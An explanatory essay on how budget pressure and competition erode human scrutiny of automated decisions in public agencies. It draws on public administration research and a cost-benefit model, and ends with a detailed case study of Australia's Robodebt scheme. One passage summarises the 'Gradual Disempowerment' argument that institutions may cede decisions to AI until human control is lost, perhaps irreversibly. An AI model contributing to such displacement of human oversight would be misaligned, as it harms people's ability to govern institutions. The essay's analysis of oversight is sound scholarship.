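# Cost pressure and the weakening of scrutiny over automated decisions in public institutions

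## What it means to scrutinise an automated decision

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make official decisions or to advise the officials who make them. Welfare agencies use it to work out who qualifies for a payment, care agencies to set how much support a person gets, and tax offices to choose whom to investigate. Australian agencies have used it since 2001, according to Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*. New South Wales alone had more than 275 such tools when iTnews published *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*, and researchers there expected the number to grow by 50 per cent within three years.

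Scrutiny of automated decisions is any step at which someone can question a system, or one of its decisions, and change the result. A complaints line that only records objections does not count. Software can make decisions faster, cheaper and more uniform, but critics fear that cutting costs also removes the people and procedures that would catch its mistakes. Officials may then accept whatever the software produces, or the software may decide matters that needed a person's judgement.

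### One claim and the points where someone can question it

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch municipality, which they gave an invented name, and Avola, the software its caseworkers use for welfare claims. Avola is a rules engine that compares each claim with coded conditions from welfare law and recommends whether to find the applicant eligible. In one scenario, a government record about the applicant is out of date, so Avola recommends refusal. The researchers wrote this scenario as a possible failure, not one they had observed, after staff from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups had helped them map the system.

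The earliest chance to object to a system is before it is bought. The city's aldermen commission the system and approve or reject it, relying on what staff report from risk assessments. Nobody depends on the software yet, so an alderman can still ask whether the city should have it, and lawyers can ask whether the planned rules match the statute. Lawyers often don't get that chance. The New South Wales Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government there, found that fewer than half of the systems reported to the researchers had any legal input at the design stage, according to iTnews.

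Testing comes next. Legal experts validate Avola's coded rules. A good test would include claims with outdated or conflicting records, but the city's impact assessment mentions "legal tests" without describing them, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone tried such a case. Some agencies also run a pilot on real people. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a pilot that HMRC, Britain's tax authority, ran in 2024 before it widened a scheme to find parents who were still drawing Child Benefit after leaving the country. Families in such a pilot face real decisions even though the agency is still testing. For this reason, Canada applies its federal rules on automated decisions to pilots whose outputs affect actual clients, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

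Then an official can look at the case before the state acts on it. In the Dutch city the caseworker has the final say and could telephone the applicant, discover the out-of-date record and approve the claim. HMRC's pilot included a test applied before the state acted against someone, which can be called an upfront check. Staff looked in payroll records for signs that the parent still had a job in Britain, and left the parent alone if they found them. This is the last point at which anyone can prevent the loss rather than repair it afterwards.

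Claimants must appeal or complain to get a wrong decision corrected. In the Dutch city, a complaint goes to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may be the person who missed the error. A dissatisfied claimant can then go to the municipal ombudsman or a civil court. Each route can correct only the decision being challenged, so it won't help another applicant who has the same outdated record but never complains.

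An audit can reveal patterns across many cases that no single file would show, provided that somebody has kept the figures. The Dutch municipality had not tracked error rates for Avola. Staff said in the impact assessment that error was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". De Troya and colleagues found no evidence of rights violations in that document, but neither they nor an ombudsman could have used it to check the staff's claim about error. Access to the software also matters. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version before the June 2025 update, required departments that license a supplier's product to keep the right to test it and to let outside parties audit it.

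### Fixed rules and machine learning

An automated decision system is software, from fixed rules to machine learning, that makes or recommends an official decision. Governments disagree about how simple software can be and still count. Canada's definition covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker, even if it only gives an official a score or a summary. It excludes software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, asks agencies in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* to disclose all such tools, including simple calculators. The Australian boundary is safer for studying failures, because even a simple calculation can be the wrong one to make.

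Some automated systems apply rules that a person has written, such as refusing an application if savings exceed a given sum. A lawyer can compare that rule with the statute. In machine learning, a program derives criteria from past cases and uses them to score new ones. Because nobody wrote those criteria, reading them may not help, and reviewers have to judge them largely by their results on cases where the right answer is known.

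Most of the systems behind the best-known public disputes relied on simple calculations and record matching rather than AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched welfare records with tax data and averaged a year's income across fortnights. Michigan's unemployment agency compared claimants' records with employers' and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. HMRC matched airline data held by the Home Office with its list of Child Benefit claimants. The Dutch childcare benefits system is an exception. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes it as an AI algorithm that used nationality, among other criteria, to flag applicants for extra checks.

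Simple software is easier to inspect than complex software, so failures of inspection are harder to excuse. It can also do as much damage. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, contrast "retail bias", the unfairness of one official whose reach is limited, with "wholesale bias", where a single mechanism treats everyone in a large group the same unfair way. A mistaken line in a rules engine is wholesale in this sense, whether or not the program is considered intelligent.

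### What there is to ask, and who can act on the answer

Scrutiny of an automated decision may concern competence or values. The competence question is whether the system gets the facts and the law right, and how often. Test cases, error rates and appeal outcomes help answer it. The value question is whether the system serves the right aim, and whether a machine should make the decision at all. An agency might identify absent parents very accurately, yet people could still disagree about whether it should stop a family's payment before asking for proof. Greater accuracy would reduce the number of innocent families harmed, but someone would still have to judge how many are acceptable.

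Lawyers have a rough way to spot decisions where the value question is pressing. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), written for officials who commission Australian federal legislation, advises that automation is riskier the more human cognition a decision requires. Its typical examples are decisions that call for evaluative judgement or give the official discretion. Discretion is an official's legal and practical freedom to judge a case on its particulars, so an official who has full legal power but only four minutes to use it has little discretion.

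An official uses that freedom by overriding the system, which means replacing its output with a different decision. Overrides need scrutiny too, because an official can replace a correct output with a wrong decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials to consider whether a person affected by a substituted decision can have it reviewed on its merits. Checks on overrides can also discourage officials from disagreeing with the system. De Troya and colleagues raise the possibility that Avola's caseworkers, who are short of time, hesitate to disagree because they would have to write a justification for quality assurance staff. Agreeing takes less work if it needs no such explanation.

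Governments commonly promise a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The Dutch caseworker is in the loop, but an official of any rank who sees only a monthly dashboard is not.

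Having a human reviewer does not by itself make the review real. The same work lists what the reviewer needs, including a clear understanding that they may override the system, training that includes cases where it is known to be wrong, and information about the output's basis and limits at the moment of decision. Overriding must also not harm the reviewer's career when managers count throughput. Adensamer and colleagues argue that a caseworker cannot be held responsible for a discriminatory system's results if the employer has not equipped them to understand or change it, because "responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making".

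### Following the machine, and having no one to stop it

Even a well-placed reviewer may rely too heavily on the software. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system raises no alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. Researchers first described it in aircraft crews. Skitka describes two forms in *Automation*, a report to NASA on flight-simulator and other experiments. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite that information. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

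Both errors can occur at a welfare office. A caseworker makes a commission error by refusing the Dutch applicant on Avola's recommendation when a letter in the file shows the correct details. If a fraud filter misses an obviously forged payslip and the caseworker pays the claim, that is an omission error. Kazim and Tomlinson link commission errors to software that recommends and omission errors to software that alerts. This suggests different remedies, since a warning to distrust recommendations does little to help an official who has received no alert.

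There is no agreed vocabulary for failures of scrutiny. Adensamer and colleagues call the failure to watch a system closely "complacency" and distinguish it from automation bias. The European Union's AI Act defines automation bias as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find this definition legally convenient but scientifically simplified. It also fits omission errors awkwardly, because those arise when the system produces no output.

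Deference is the conduct of a person who has the power to decide but accepts the machine's output without independent judgement. Automation bias can cause it, but so can a quota, a fear of reprimand or an instruction from a superior. The distinction matters under cost pressure, because training people to notice their bias will not help officials who already doubt the output but lack the time to say so. A high rate of agreement with the machine does not prove deference, since a reviewer may have read the file and reached the same answer independently.

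Revenue NSW, which collects unpaid fines in New South Wales, used software to check whether a debtor met the criteria for a garnishee order, which takes money owed from a person's bank account or wages. Most criteria were numerical, such as an age between 18 and 70, although a machine learning model also helped to exclude vulnerable people. A human reviewer had the power to refuse the order, but the state Ombudsman, quoted by FST Media, found that if "all the traffic lights were green" the reviewer approved it without specifically considering the debtor's file.

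Misplaced delegation occurs when a machine decides a matter that needed human judgement and no person can change the result. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA* notice, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 on software that cancelled income support automatically, without taking the job seeker's circumstances into account. Better training for reviewers would not have helped at the point of cancellation, because the process had no reviewer. A later appeal might restore a payment, but only for someone who knew to appeal and could manage without the money in the meantime.

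### How much time a review takes

Reviewers' time costs money, so an agency can save by employing fewer of them. In a hypothetical agency, software produces 10,000 cases a week and an official spends 20 minutes reviewing each. The reviews take about 3,333 staff hours, the weekly work of roughly 95 people on 35 hours each. If the agency halves that staff and still reviews every case, officials have an average of 10 minutes for each.

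| Illustration | Staff hours a week | Cases a week | Minutes per case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 3,333 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Half the staff | 1,667 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Half the staff, twice the cases | 1,667 | 20,000 | 5 |

The last row is included because, as Adensamer and colleagues observe, agencies often expect officials to make more decisions once they have software to support them. The agency could instead protect the 20 minutes and review only 5,000 cases. Each week, the other 5,000 would then either join a backlog or take effect without review.

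Halving the time allowed for each case can remove much more than half of the scrutiny. If opening the file and reading the recommendation take eight minutes, cutting the allowance from 20 minutes to ten reduces the time for independent checking from 12 minutes to two. The cut also makes it harder to disagree with the recommendation. If an official needs a further 20 minutes to justify an override in writing, that now uses up the time for two other cases instead of one.

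An agency can also cut staff without reducing scrutiny. If the software collects the payslips and records that officials used to hunt for, and this saves ten minutes of clerical work per case, half the staff can give the cases as much thought as before. An auditor could not distinguish that agency from one whose officials have stopped reading the files by headcount alone. The auditor would also have to know how long officials spend on the evidence, how often they override the system, and how many of the decisions they approved turn out to be wrong.

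## Why savings and competition are expected to weaken scrutiny

The claim that cheaper administration weakens scrutiny draws on public administration research and economic reasoning. Scholars have studied what happens to official judgement when an agency computerises. Economic reasoning about who pays for checks and who benefits from them suggests why an agency might stop looking for its own mistakes.

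### From officials to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how two large Dutch public services computerised. The officials who awarded student grants were street-level bureaucrats, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what those citizens receive. They judged whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. Women received smaller grants because officials assumed they could sew their own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could afford to study without help.

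The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the step before it. Printed letters required fixed categories of decision, which in turn required a standard assessment that used only certain facts about the student. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that the computer could decide applications without an official. After that, a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

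Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, because the remaining staff mostly typed forms into a computer. Later, students began entering their own data, and the typists started to disappear too. The agency was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff no longer handle individual cases and the people who design the software have the most influence over what citizens receive.

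These designers have discretion of their own. They choose how to define a vague legal term and which databases to connect, and each choice applies to everyone. In the student grant system, the administrative court did not accept how they had turned the rules on travel expenses into code.

Dutch speeding fines show how automating a law can remove officials' discretion. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system a camera recorded the car and a central agency's computer issued a fixed fine. A missing sign no longer affected the amount. Drivers could appeal to the prosecutor, but few did, and at first the agency left its telephone number off the penalty notice because it did not want drivers to contact it.

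Saving money was only one cause of these changes. Bovens and Zouridis also point to the rising number of grant applicants, laws whose "if this, then that" structure suits a computer, and the economies of scale available to a large central agency. They think a big agency will make the change only if lawyers and system designers dominate it and managers who want efficiency support them. Politicians approved the investments and amended the rules but never openly debated whether the result was desirable, though nobody had set out to avoid that debate.

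By 2014, computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). They also decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Even IT experts could barely trace the decision rules, because programmers had been adding to the old software for years. Ministers and senior managers kept their legal authority because they still had to approve new software applications, but they could approve a change without seeing how it affected a case. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* uses the term "oversight fallacy" for formal review that continues after the important judgements were already made during design.

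Zouridis and colleagues limit the Dutch argument to "decision factories" such as tax and benefit offices, and make no claims about schools, courts or social work. They also cite research in which officials kept some freedom by choosing what to enter into the system. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) similarly argues that AI redistributes discretion across an institution rather than simply reducing it. If so, scrutiny has to move to the design stage along with the discretion, but the New South Wales Ombudsman found that it often had not.

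Bovens and Zouridis proposed several ways to strengthen scrutiny of automated decisions. Parliament could review how an agency translates a law into software, citizens could ask for a person to assess unusual circumstances, and agencies could publish their decision trees. All of these need staff, so an agency that automated to save money has a reason to resist them.

### Artificial discretion and administrative evil

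Machine learning complicates the Dutch account, because no designer writes the criteria that the software applies. In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy define discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions, and call it artificial when AI does the work. They compare people with AI across tasks that vary in how specific they are and how complex their surroundings are. In their analysis, AI can handle more cases, lower the cost and improve the quality of decisions, but it also raises serious concerns about fairness, managers' ability to control it and public acceptance.

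Managers can see the software's benefits more easily than its possible harms. Monthly accounts show how many cases the agency handled and what they cost, but unfair treatment of a group goes unnoticed unless someone collects the data needed to find it. An agency that needs to save money can therefore have precise reasons to buy the software and only vague reasons not to, even when everyone acts in good faith.

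Young and Bullock examined the moral side of the problem with Johannes Himmelreich and Kyoung-Cheol Kim in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (2021). Administrative evil is serious, unnecessary harm that officials cause in their ordinary work, often while believing they are doing right. The paper explains such harm through agency theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) and cannot fully observe the agent's ability or conduct.

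This lack of information causes two problems. Adverse selection arises before the principal hands over the task. The principal can't tell a good agent from a bad one, so it may choose badly. Moral hazard arises afterwards, when the agent can neglect the task or pursue other aims without being noticed. A welfare agency that buys a fraud filter may face both. It can't tell from a sales demonstration how often the filter will accuse honest claimants, so it may buy a bad one. Once the filter is running, a supervisor can see that a caseworker closed 60 files but not whether the caseworker read them.

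The paper traces administrative evil to individual, organisational and cultural causes. In the welfare agency, a caseworker may see a risk score and never meet the family that loses its income. The organisation divides the work among a supplier, a purchasing team and caseworkers, and each can assume that someone else has tested the filter. In a culture where colleagues judge officials by speed and measurable results, anyone who asks whether the filter should exist will seem obstructive.

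The paper's six propositions, some descriptive and others normative, concern how AI may make unnecessary harm more or less likely. For instance, software that records each step of a decision could make a careless official easier to detect. The theory therefore does not predict that every automated agency will do harm. It focuses on what the people in charge can observe, and they have to spend money to observe it.

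The idea of administrative evil is disputed. Virtanen, Lehtonen and Raisio (2022) trace it to Adams and Balfour in 1998 and find that its status as a concept is still somewhat unclear after two decades in textbooks. Heidelberg (2026), in *Obeying Nobody*, argues that administrative evil is the ordinary condition of modern administration, where procedure is designed to replace judgement, and that algorithmic governance now puts this into practice. This is a strong criticism of bureaucracy, but it can't explain why one agency keeps its checks while a similar one drops them.

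Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI need not dissolve responsibility. They attribute "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility disappears between people and machines, to choices about how to design the technology and the institution. Their remedy includes clear lines of human accountability and staff who can verify that the system works. Both are possible, but verification takes staff time that an agency must pay for.

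### What a check costs and who benefits

No agency can check everything. Zouridis and colleagues note that a tax authority would need far more staff than it has to examine every return in full. An agency has to choose which checks are worth their cost, and the public may choose differently. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a check costs an agency 8 units of currency per case (*c*). The software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases (*e*), and the check catches 60 per cent of those errors (*d*). Each uncaught error does 1,000 units of harm (*L*). The agency bears only 10 per cent of that harm (*b*), through appeals, complaints and compensation. Claimants and the people who support them bear the rest.

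The average harm that the check prevents in each case is:

*e* × *d* × *L* = 0.05 × 0.60 × 1,000 = 30

The check prevents harm of 30 and costs 8, so the public gains from it. However, only a tenth of that harm, or 3, would fall on the agency. The agency would spend 8 to save 3, so it drops the check.

| Error rate | Harm prevented per case | Agency's own saving | Cost of check | Better for the public | Better for the agency's budget |
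|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 0.60 | 8 | Drop it | Drop it |
| 5% | 30 | 3 | 8 | Keep it | Drop it |
| 15% | 90 | 9 | 8 | Keep it | Keep it |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, the check costs more than the harm it prevents, and the agency is right to drop it. The check is worthwhile for the public once the error rate passes *c* / (*d* × *L*), or about 1.3 per cent, but it is worthwhile for the agency's budget only above *c* / (*b* × *d* × *L*), or about 13.3 per cent. Between those rates, an agency that considers only its own costs will drop a check that the public would want to keep.

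The agency's share of the harm also depends on the type of error. The agency bears most of the loss when the software overpays someone, but it keeps the money when the software wrongly refuses a claimant who never appeals. To catch and correct that refusal, the agency would have to pay for staff time as well as the claim. An agency guided by its budget alone would therefore look closely for overpayments and make almost no effort to find wrongful refusals.

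An agency that drops a check also loses the evidence that would justify keeping it. If an automated system gets 5 per cent of 10,000 cases wrong, it makes 500 errors. A check that catches 300 of them leaves 200 to reach claimants. If one in ten of those claimants appeals successfully, the agency learns of 20 more errors, for a total of 320. Without the check, all 500 errors reach claimants, and the same rate of successful appeals reveals only 50.

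The number of people harmed has risen from 200 to 500, but the agency appears to have improved because recorded errors have fallen from 320 to 50. A manager who measures accuracy by successful appeals will see an error rate of 0.5 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, the check would prevent only 3 units of harm per case, so dropping it looks sensible. Even if the true rate doubled to 10 per cent, the rate based on appeals would be only 1 per cent, and the check would still look too expensive.

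The agency could keep most of this information by checking a random sample. Checking 500 of the 10,000 cases would cost 4,000 instead of 80,000 and would reveal about 15 errors. If the agency knew that the check caught 60 per cent of errors, it could estimate that about 25 of the 500 cases, or 5 per cent, were wrong. The estimate would be rough, but far closer than the one from appeals. Cost is therefore a much weaker excuse for having no idea of the error rate than for not checking every case.

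Cutting reviewers' time can also lead managers to abolish the check. Suppose the agency halves the time for each review, which lowers the cost from 8 to 4, and rushed officials now catch only 6 per cent of errors. The check then prevents only 3 of harm per case, less than it costs. A manager who abolishes it is right that the rushed check isn't worth its cost, but a properly funded one would have been. If no later review can correct the decision, abolishing the check turns deference into misplaced delegation.

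The calculation leaves out some costs and some harms. Overriding a correct decision does harm, which counts against the value of the check. An average loss of 1,000 may combine one person's minor inconvenience with another's eviction. The formula also can't settle the value question, because errors can be counted only where there is an agreed right answer.

### Four kinds of competition

Several kinds of competition can add to the pressure on an agency's budget. One is between suppliers who bid for a contract on price. The agency can easily compare their prices but may have no way to compare the accuracy of their systems. A supplier that pays for careful testing has to charge more, and may lose to a cheaper rival unless it can prove that its product is better.

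There is evidence that buyers lack this information. Hickok and Hu (2024), in *Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights*, complain that vendors need not show that a product works in the real world, or disclose its performance and the risks they accepted. Vendors can also refuse requests for such information by claiming trade secrecy. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, lists the difficulty of overseeing purchased systems among the concerns critics had already raised about earlier technologies. These are the conditions for adverse selection, but the claim that bidding on price then drives out the more careful suppliers is still an inference from economic theory.

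Agencies also compete for money within government. A department may win funding for a system by promising that it will pay for itself, and the finance ministry may then cut the promised saving from the department's future budgets. After that, any check that slows or reverses decisions leaves a gap in the department's budget. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a savings target, and officials in Michigan and the Netherlands expected fraud detection to pay for itself. A savings target is evidence of pressure on an agency, but it does not prove that the agency was competing with others for funds.

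Payment by results can give a private contractor a direct financial interest in refusing claims. If a contractor receives 10 per cent of the spending it prevents, refusing a claim worth 1,000 earns it 100. It would lose that fee if a check reversed the refusal, and it might also have to pay for the check. A contract could counter this incentive by penalising refusals that are overturned on appeal. US Medicare has adopted a scheme that pays reviewers from the spending they prevent. Whether such a scheme leads to more wrongful refusals depends on the penalties and audits that come with it.

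Schmitz and Bryson make the broadest argument, suggesting that public bodies may have to adopt AI to keep up with companies and other outsiders that use it. This is most plausible for a tax authority whose wealthiest taxpayers use AI to find loopholes. It is less convincing for a welfare office, which has no rival that could take its claimants and would not go out of business if it refused to automate.

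Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that states and economies have served human interests partly because they needed people to make them work. As AI takes over that work, institutions need people less, and those that hand over more decisions can outcompete those that keep people in charge. Votes and laws may remain, but they have less effect on what institutions do. This can happen without anyone planning it, and they warn that it could become effectively irreversible.

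In a public agency, the loss would include the staff who might have objected. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, and that this variety allows someone to question an instruction or expose wrongdoing. An agency that replaces many officials with one system may lose this protection even if the system makes fewer mistakes. Schmitz and Bryson add that the agency may come to depend on a supplier that could go bankrupt or lose interest in the product. So far these are arguments about where competition could lead, not evidence that a race has already weakened checks in benefit offices.

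### The case for automation

A fair test of automation compares the software with the officials an agency actually has, and this comparison is central to the case for government AI in *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022). People get tired, favour information that confirms their beliefs and treat others differently by race. The paper cites research which found that US disability benefit decisions differed markedly from one official to another, and that criminal sentences varied with the defendant's race. Having a human decide does not help an applicant who happens to get a harsh official.

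They also cite estimates of how much better an algorithm could do. In one study of bail decisions, machine learning could have reduced jailing rates by up to 42 per cent with no increase in crime. In another, environmental regulators could have found up to 600 per cent more violators by using it to choose which sites to inspect. These estimates don't show how an agency would use the software once it also had to cut staff, but they do show that refusing to automate can cause harm too.

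Uniformity is another advantage. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, sees AI as a possible remedy for inconsistent decisions and departures from policy by low-level officials, but warns that its reasoning is opaque. Coglianese and Lai add that an agency may find it easier to correct one algorithm than to retrain many people. That is a good reply to the fear that a single mistake will affect everyone, but only if someone notices the mistake. An agency that has stopped checking could leave it in place for years.

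Coglianese and Lai even argue that machine learning could make government more accountable, because its designers have to state its goal with mathematical precision, while an official's real motives are harder to inspect. But a precise goal can still be the wrong one, and the Dutch experience suggests that old software can become almost impossible to trace even when it only applies written rules. Coglianese and Lai's reassurance about private suppliers also depends on operators acting responsibly under active government oversight. If the cost argument is right, agencies will cut back on that oversight. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how agencies behave under budget pressure rather than what the technology can do.

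Full automation may also be safer than partial automation. Bovens and Zouridis cite a Dutch study by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. An agency might do better to automate simple cases completely and give the rest to people who know they have to decide for themselves.

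Dutch agencies already divided their work in roughly this way. The computer decided routine child benefit claims, and officials handled those that it flagged for possible fraud or that involved another country and lacked data. This division can give difficult cases more attention than before. For example, an office with 100 staff hours to review 1,000 claims has six minutes for each. If software settles 770 of the claims and the office keeps all its staff, officials have about 26 minutes for each of the other 230. If the office cuts staff in the same proportion, they still have six minutes for each, although the remaining claims are the hardest.

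The division also depends on the software identifying hard cases. It may class a claim with an out-of-date record as routine, so the claim never reaches an official who could telephone the claimant. Zouridis and colleagues point out that officials in these agencies handle only the cases the system rejects or flags. Extra time for difficult cases won't help a person whose case the software has wrongly classed as easy.

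Some of the Dutch child benefit cases went to officials only because translating the law into code was too complicated or expensive. As software becomes cheaper, this accidental protection against full automation disappears, and an agency that wants a person to decide such cases will have to choose to pay for one.

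## Australia's Robodebt scheme: a savings target and no human check

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they had been overpaid welfare and had to repay some of it. The demands came from the Robodebt scheme, which estimated fortnightly income from annual tax records. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later investigated the scheme, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out its findings. The findings draw on internal emails and sworn testimony, so they show in unusual detail how a search for savings can affect scrutiny.

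Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. Human Services paid benefits and recovered overpayments, while Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and law.

### From payslips to averages

A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, which they reported to Human Services. The tax office received annual pay figures from employers, and Human Services had been comparing the two sets of records long before Robodebt. A mismatch was a reason to investigate but did not prove an overpayment, because the person might have earned the money in months when they claimed nothing.

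Staff therefore reviewed a mismatch before the department demanded any money. They could ask the recipient or the employer for payslips, match the pay to the right fortnights and work out whether there was a debt. Each review took time, so they investigated only some mismatches. Human Services accumulated about 860,000 mismatches that it wanted to "clean up", partly by keeping old tax data that its own protocol required it to destroy. Staff seldom averaged a person's income over a longer period, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular.

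Robodebt made income averaging routine. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Human Services divided a person's annual pay, taken from tax records, equally among the fortnights of the year. The department then compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, it asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

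From July 2015 staff still handled the cases, but they relied on income averaging far more than before. In July 2016 an online system took over. Staff no longer chose which mismatches to investigate or collected payslips from employers, and the system could calculate a debt without an official looking at the case. In early 2017 the press reported that the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases staff had previously investigated in a year.

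Recipients now had to find the evidence themselves, and some needed payslips from as far back as 2010.

### How averaging invents a debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefit, correctly reporting no earnings. Their annual pay is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights.

The table uses a simplified income test, not the actual Australian one. The recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

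| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13: working, no benefit | Fortnights 14–26: on benefit, no work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | Not applicable | A$0 |
| Reduction based on the average | Not applicable | A$450 |

The false reduction is (1,000 − 100) × 0.50, or A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of A$5,850 for someone who followed the rules.

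If the same person had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the average would have been right. The method fails when income is irregular, as it is for many people who move between casual jobs and benefits. It can also miss a real debt. Someone on benefit all year who earns A$200 every second fortnight and nothing in between, and reports none of it, is overpaid A$50 in each fortnight they earn. Their average income is A$100 a fortnight, which is within the free allowance, so averaging shows no debt.

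In 2014, before ministers approved the scheme, Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with the amounts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent were different. That figure does not show how large the differences were or how many recipients would have paid too much. But it clearly showed that averaging did not calculate debts reliably, which was a strong reason not to rely on the average as the only evidence.

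### How the proposal reached Cabinet

The idea came from the Human Services branch that checked benefit claims, which was under growing pressure to do more reviews. Many in government saw welfare compliance as a dependable source of savings. In June 2014 the branch proposed using averages to decide what people were entitled to, and claimed the law already allowed it. The section it cited permits averaging only in particular circumstances. The two officials most closely involved were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew then that the plan was unlawful.

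Social Services had the expertise to notice the legal problem, and its lawyers advised in 2014 that a debt based on "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 another Social Services official strongly advised against the proposal. When the department sent its objections to Human Services, Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the work, passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then circulated a new draft of the ministerial brief with no mention of averaging or the need to change the law.

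Social Services objected again. The brief that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed in February 2015 indicated that the proposal needed legislation, but did not make the reason obvious. By the time the proposal went to the Expenditure Review Committee, the group of ministers who approve spending, the warning about legislation had been removed. Officials had written that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015 as part of a package, which was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

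A budget checklist included a question about whether each proposal required legislation. This could refer to authority to spend the money or to the legality of the whole plan, and some people later treated the answer as proof that lawyers had approved the scheme. Social Services could have attached its legal advice, but it normally shared such advice only when asked. Most of the ministers on the committee, who had the power to stop the scheme before it harmed anyone, had no way of knowing what to ask.

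The savings estimate depended on how many people would owe money and how much each would owe, and officials overestimated both. Such an estimate multiplies the two figures, so doubling both would quadruple the expected savings. Officials had also assumed that far more people would respond to letters than did in the first trials. The Royal Commission later recommended that departments document such assumptions and show them to the finance department.

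The promised savings depended on averaging. The Royal Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew this and knew that the paper was misleading, but stayed silent. Campbell called the failure to correct the paper an oversight.

The two inquiries judged the people involved differently. The Royal Commission found that Withnell had deliberately misled Cabinet, and that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal advice had apparently changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while the departments were preparing the proposal. It cleared Morrison and Campbell of corrupt conduct. Morrison (2026) argues in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the investigation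 also disproved the allegation about misleading Cabinet. However, a finding that a minister was not corrupt does not settle whether the minister asked enough questions.

### What happened to the warnings

Human Services ran a pilot in May and June 2015, first with 1,000 people and then with 1,600. About 60 per cent did not respond when the department tried to contact them. This was alarming because the process treated silence as a failure to disprove the debt. Staff drafted a brief about the pilot for Campbell, but in November Withnell decided it would not go to her. The Royal Commission thought either someone had told her the results in person, or officials were afraid to deliver bad news.

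Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw the problem in individual files. In early 2016 she told her supervisor, an internal help desk and more senior managers that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to Campbell. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. Human Services had not properly consulted front-line staff, who knew what the old checks had been catching, before introducing the scheme.

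By then the scheme was facing intense public criticism. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, made several changes, including requiring a manual step before the system used an average to calculate a debt. This put a person back into the process, but that person applied the same rule. Over the three financial years from 2017–18, averaging still contributed to between 52 and 66 per cent of debts.

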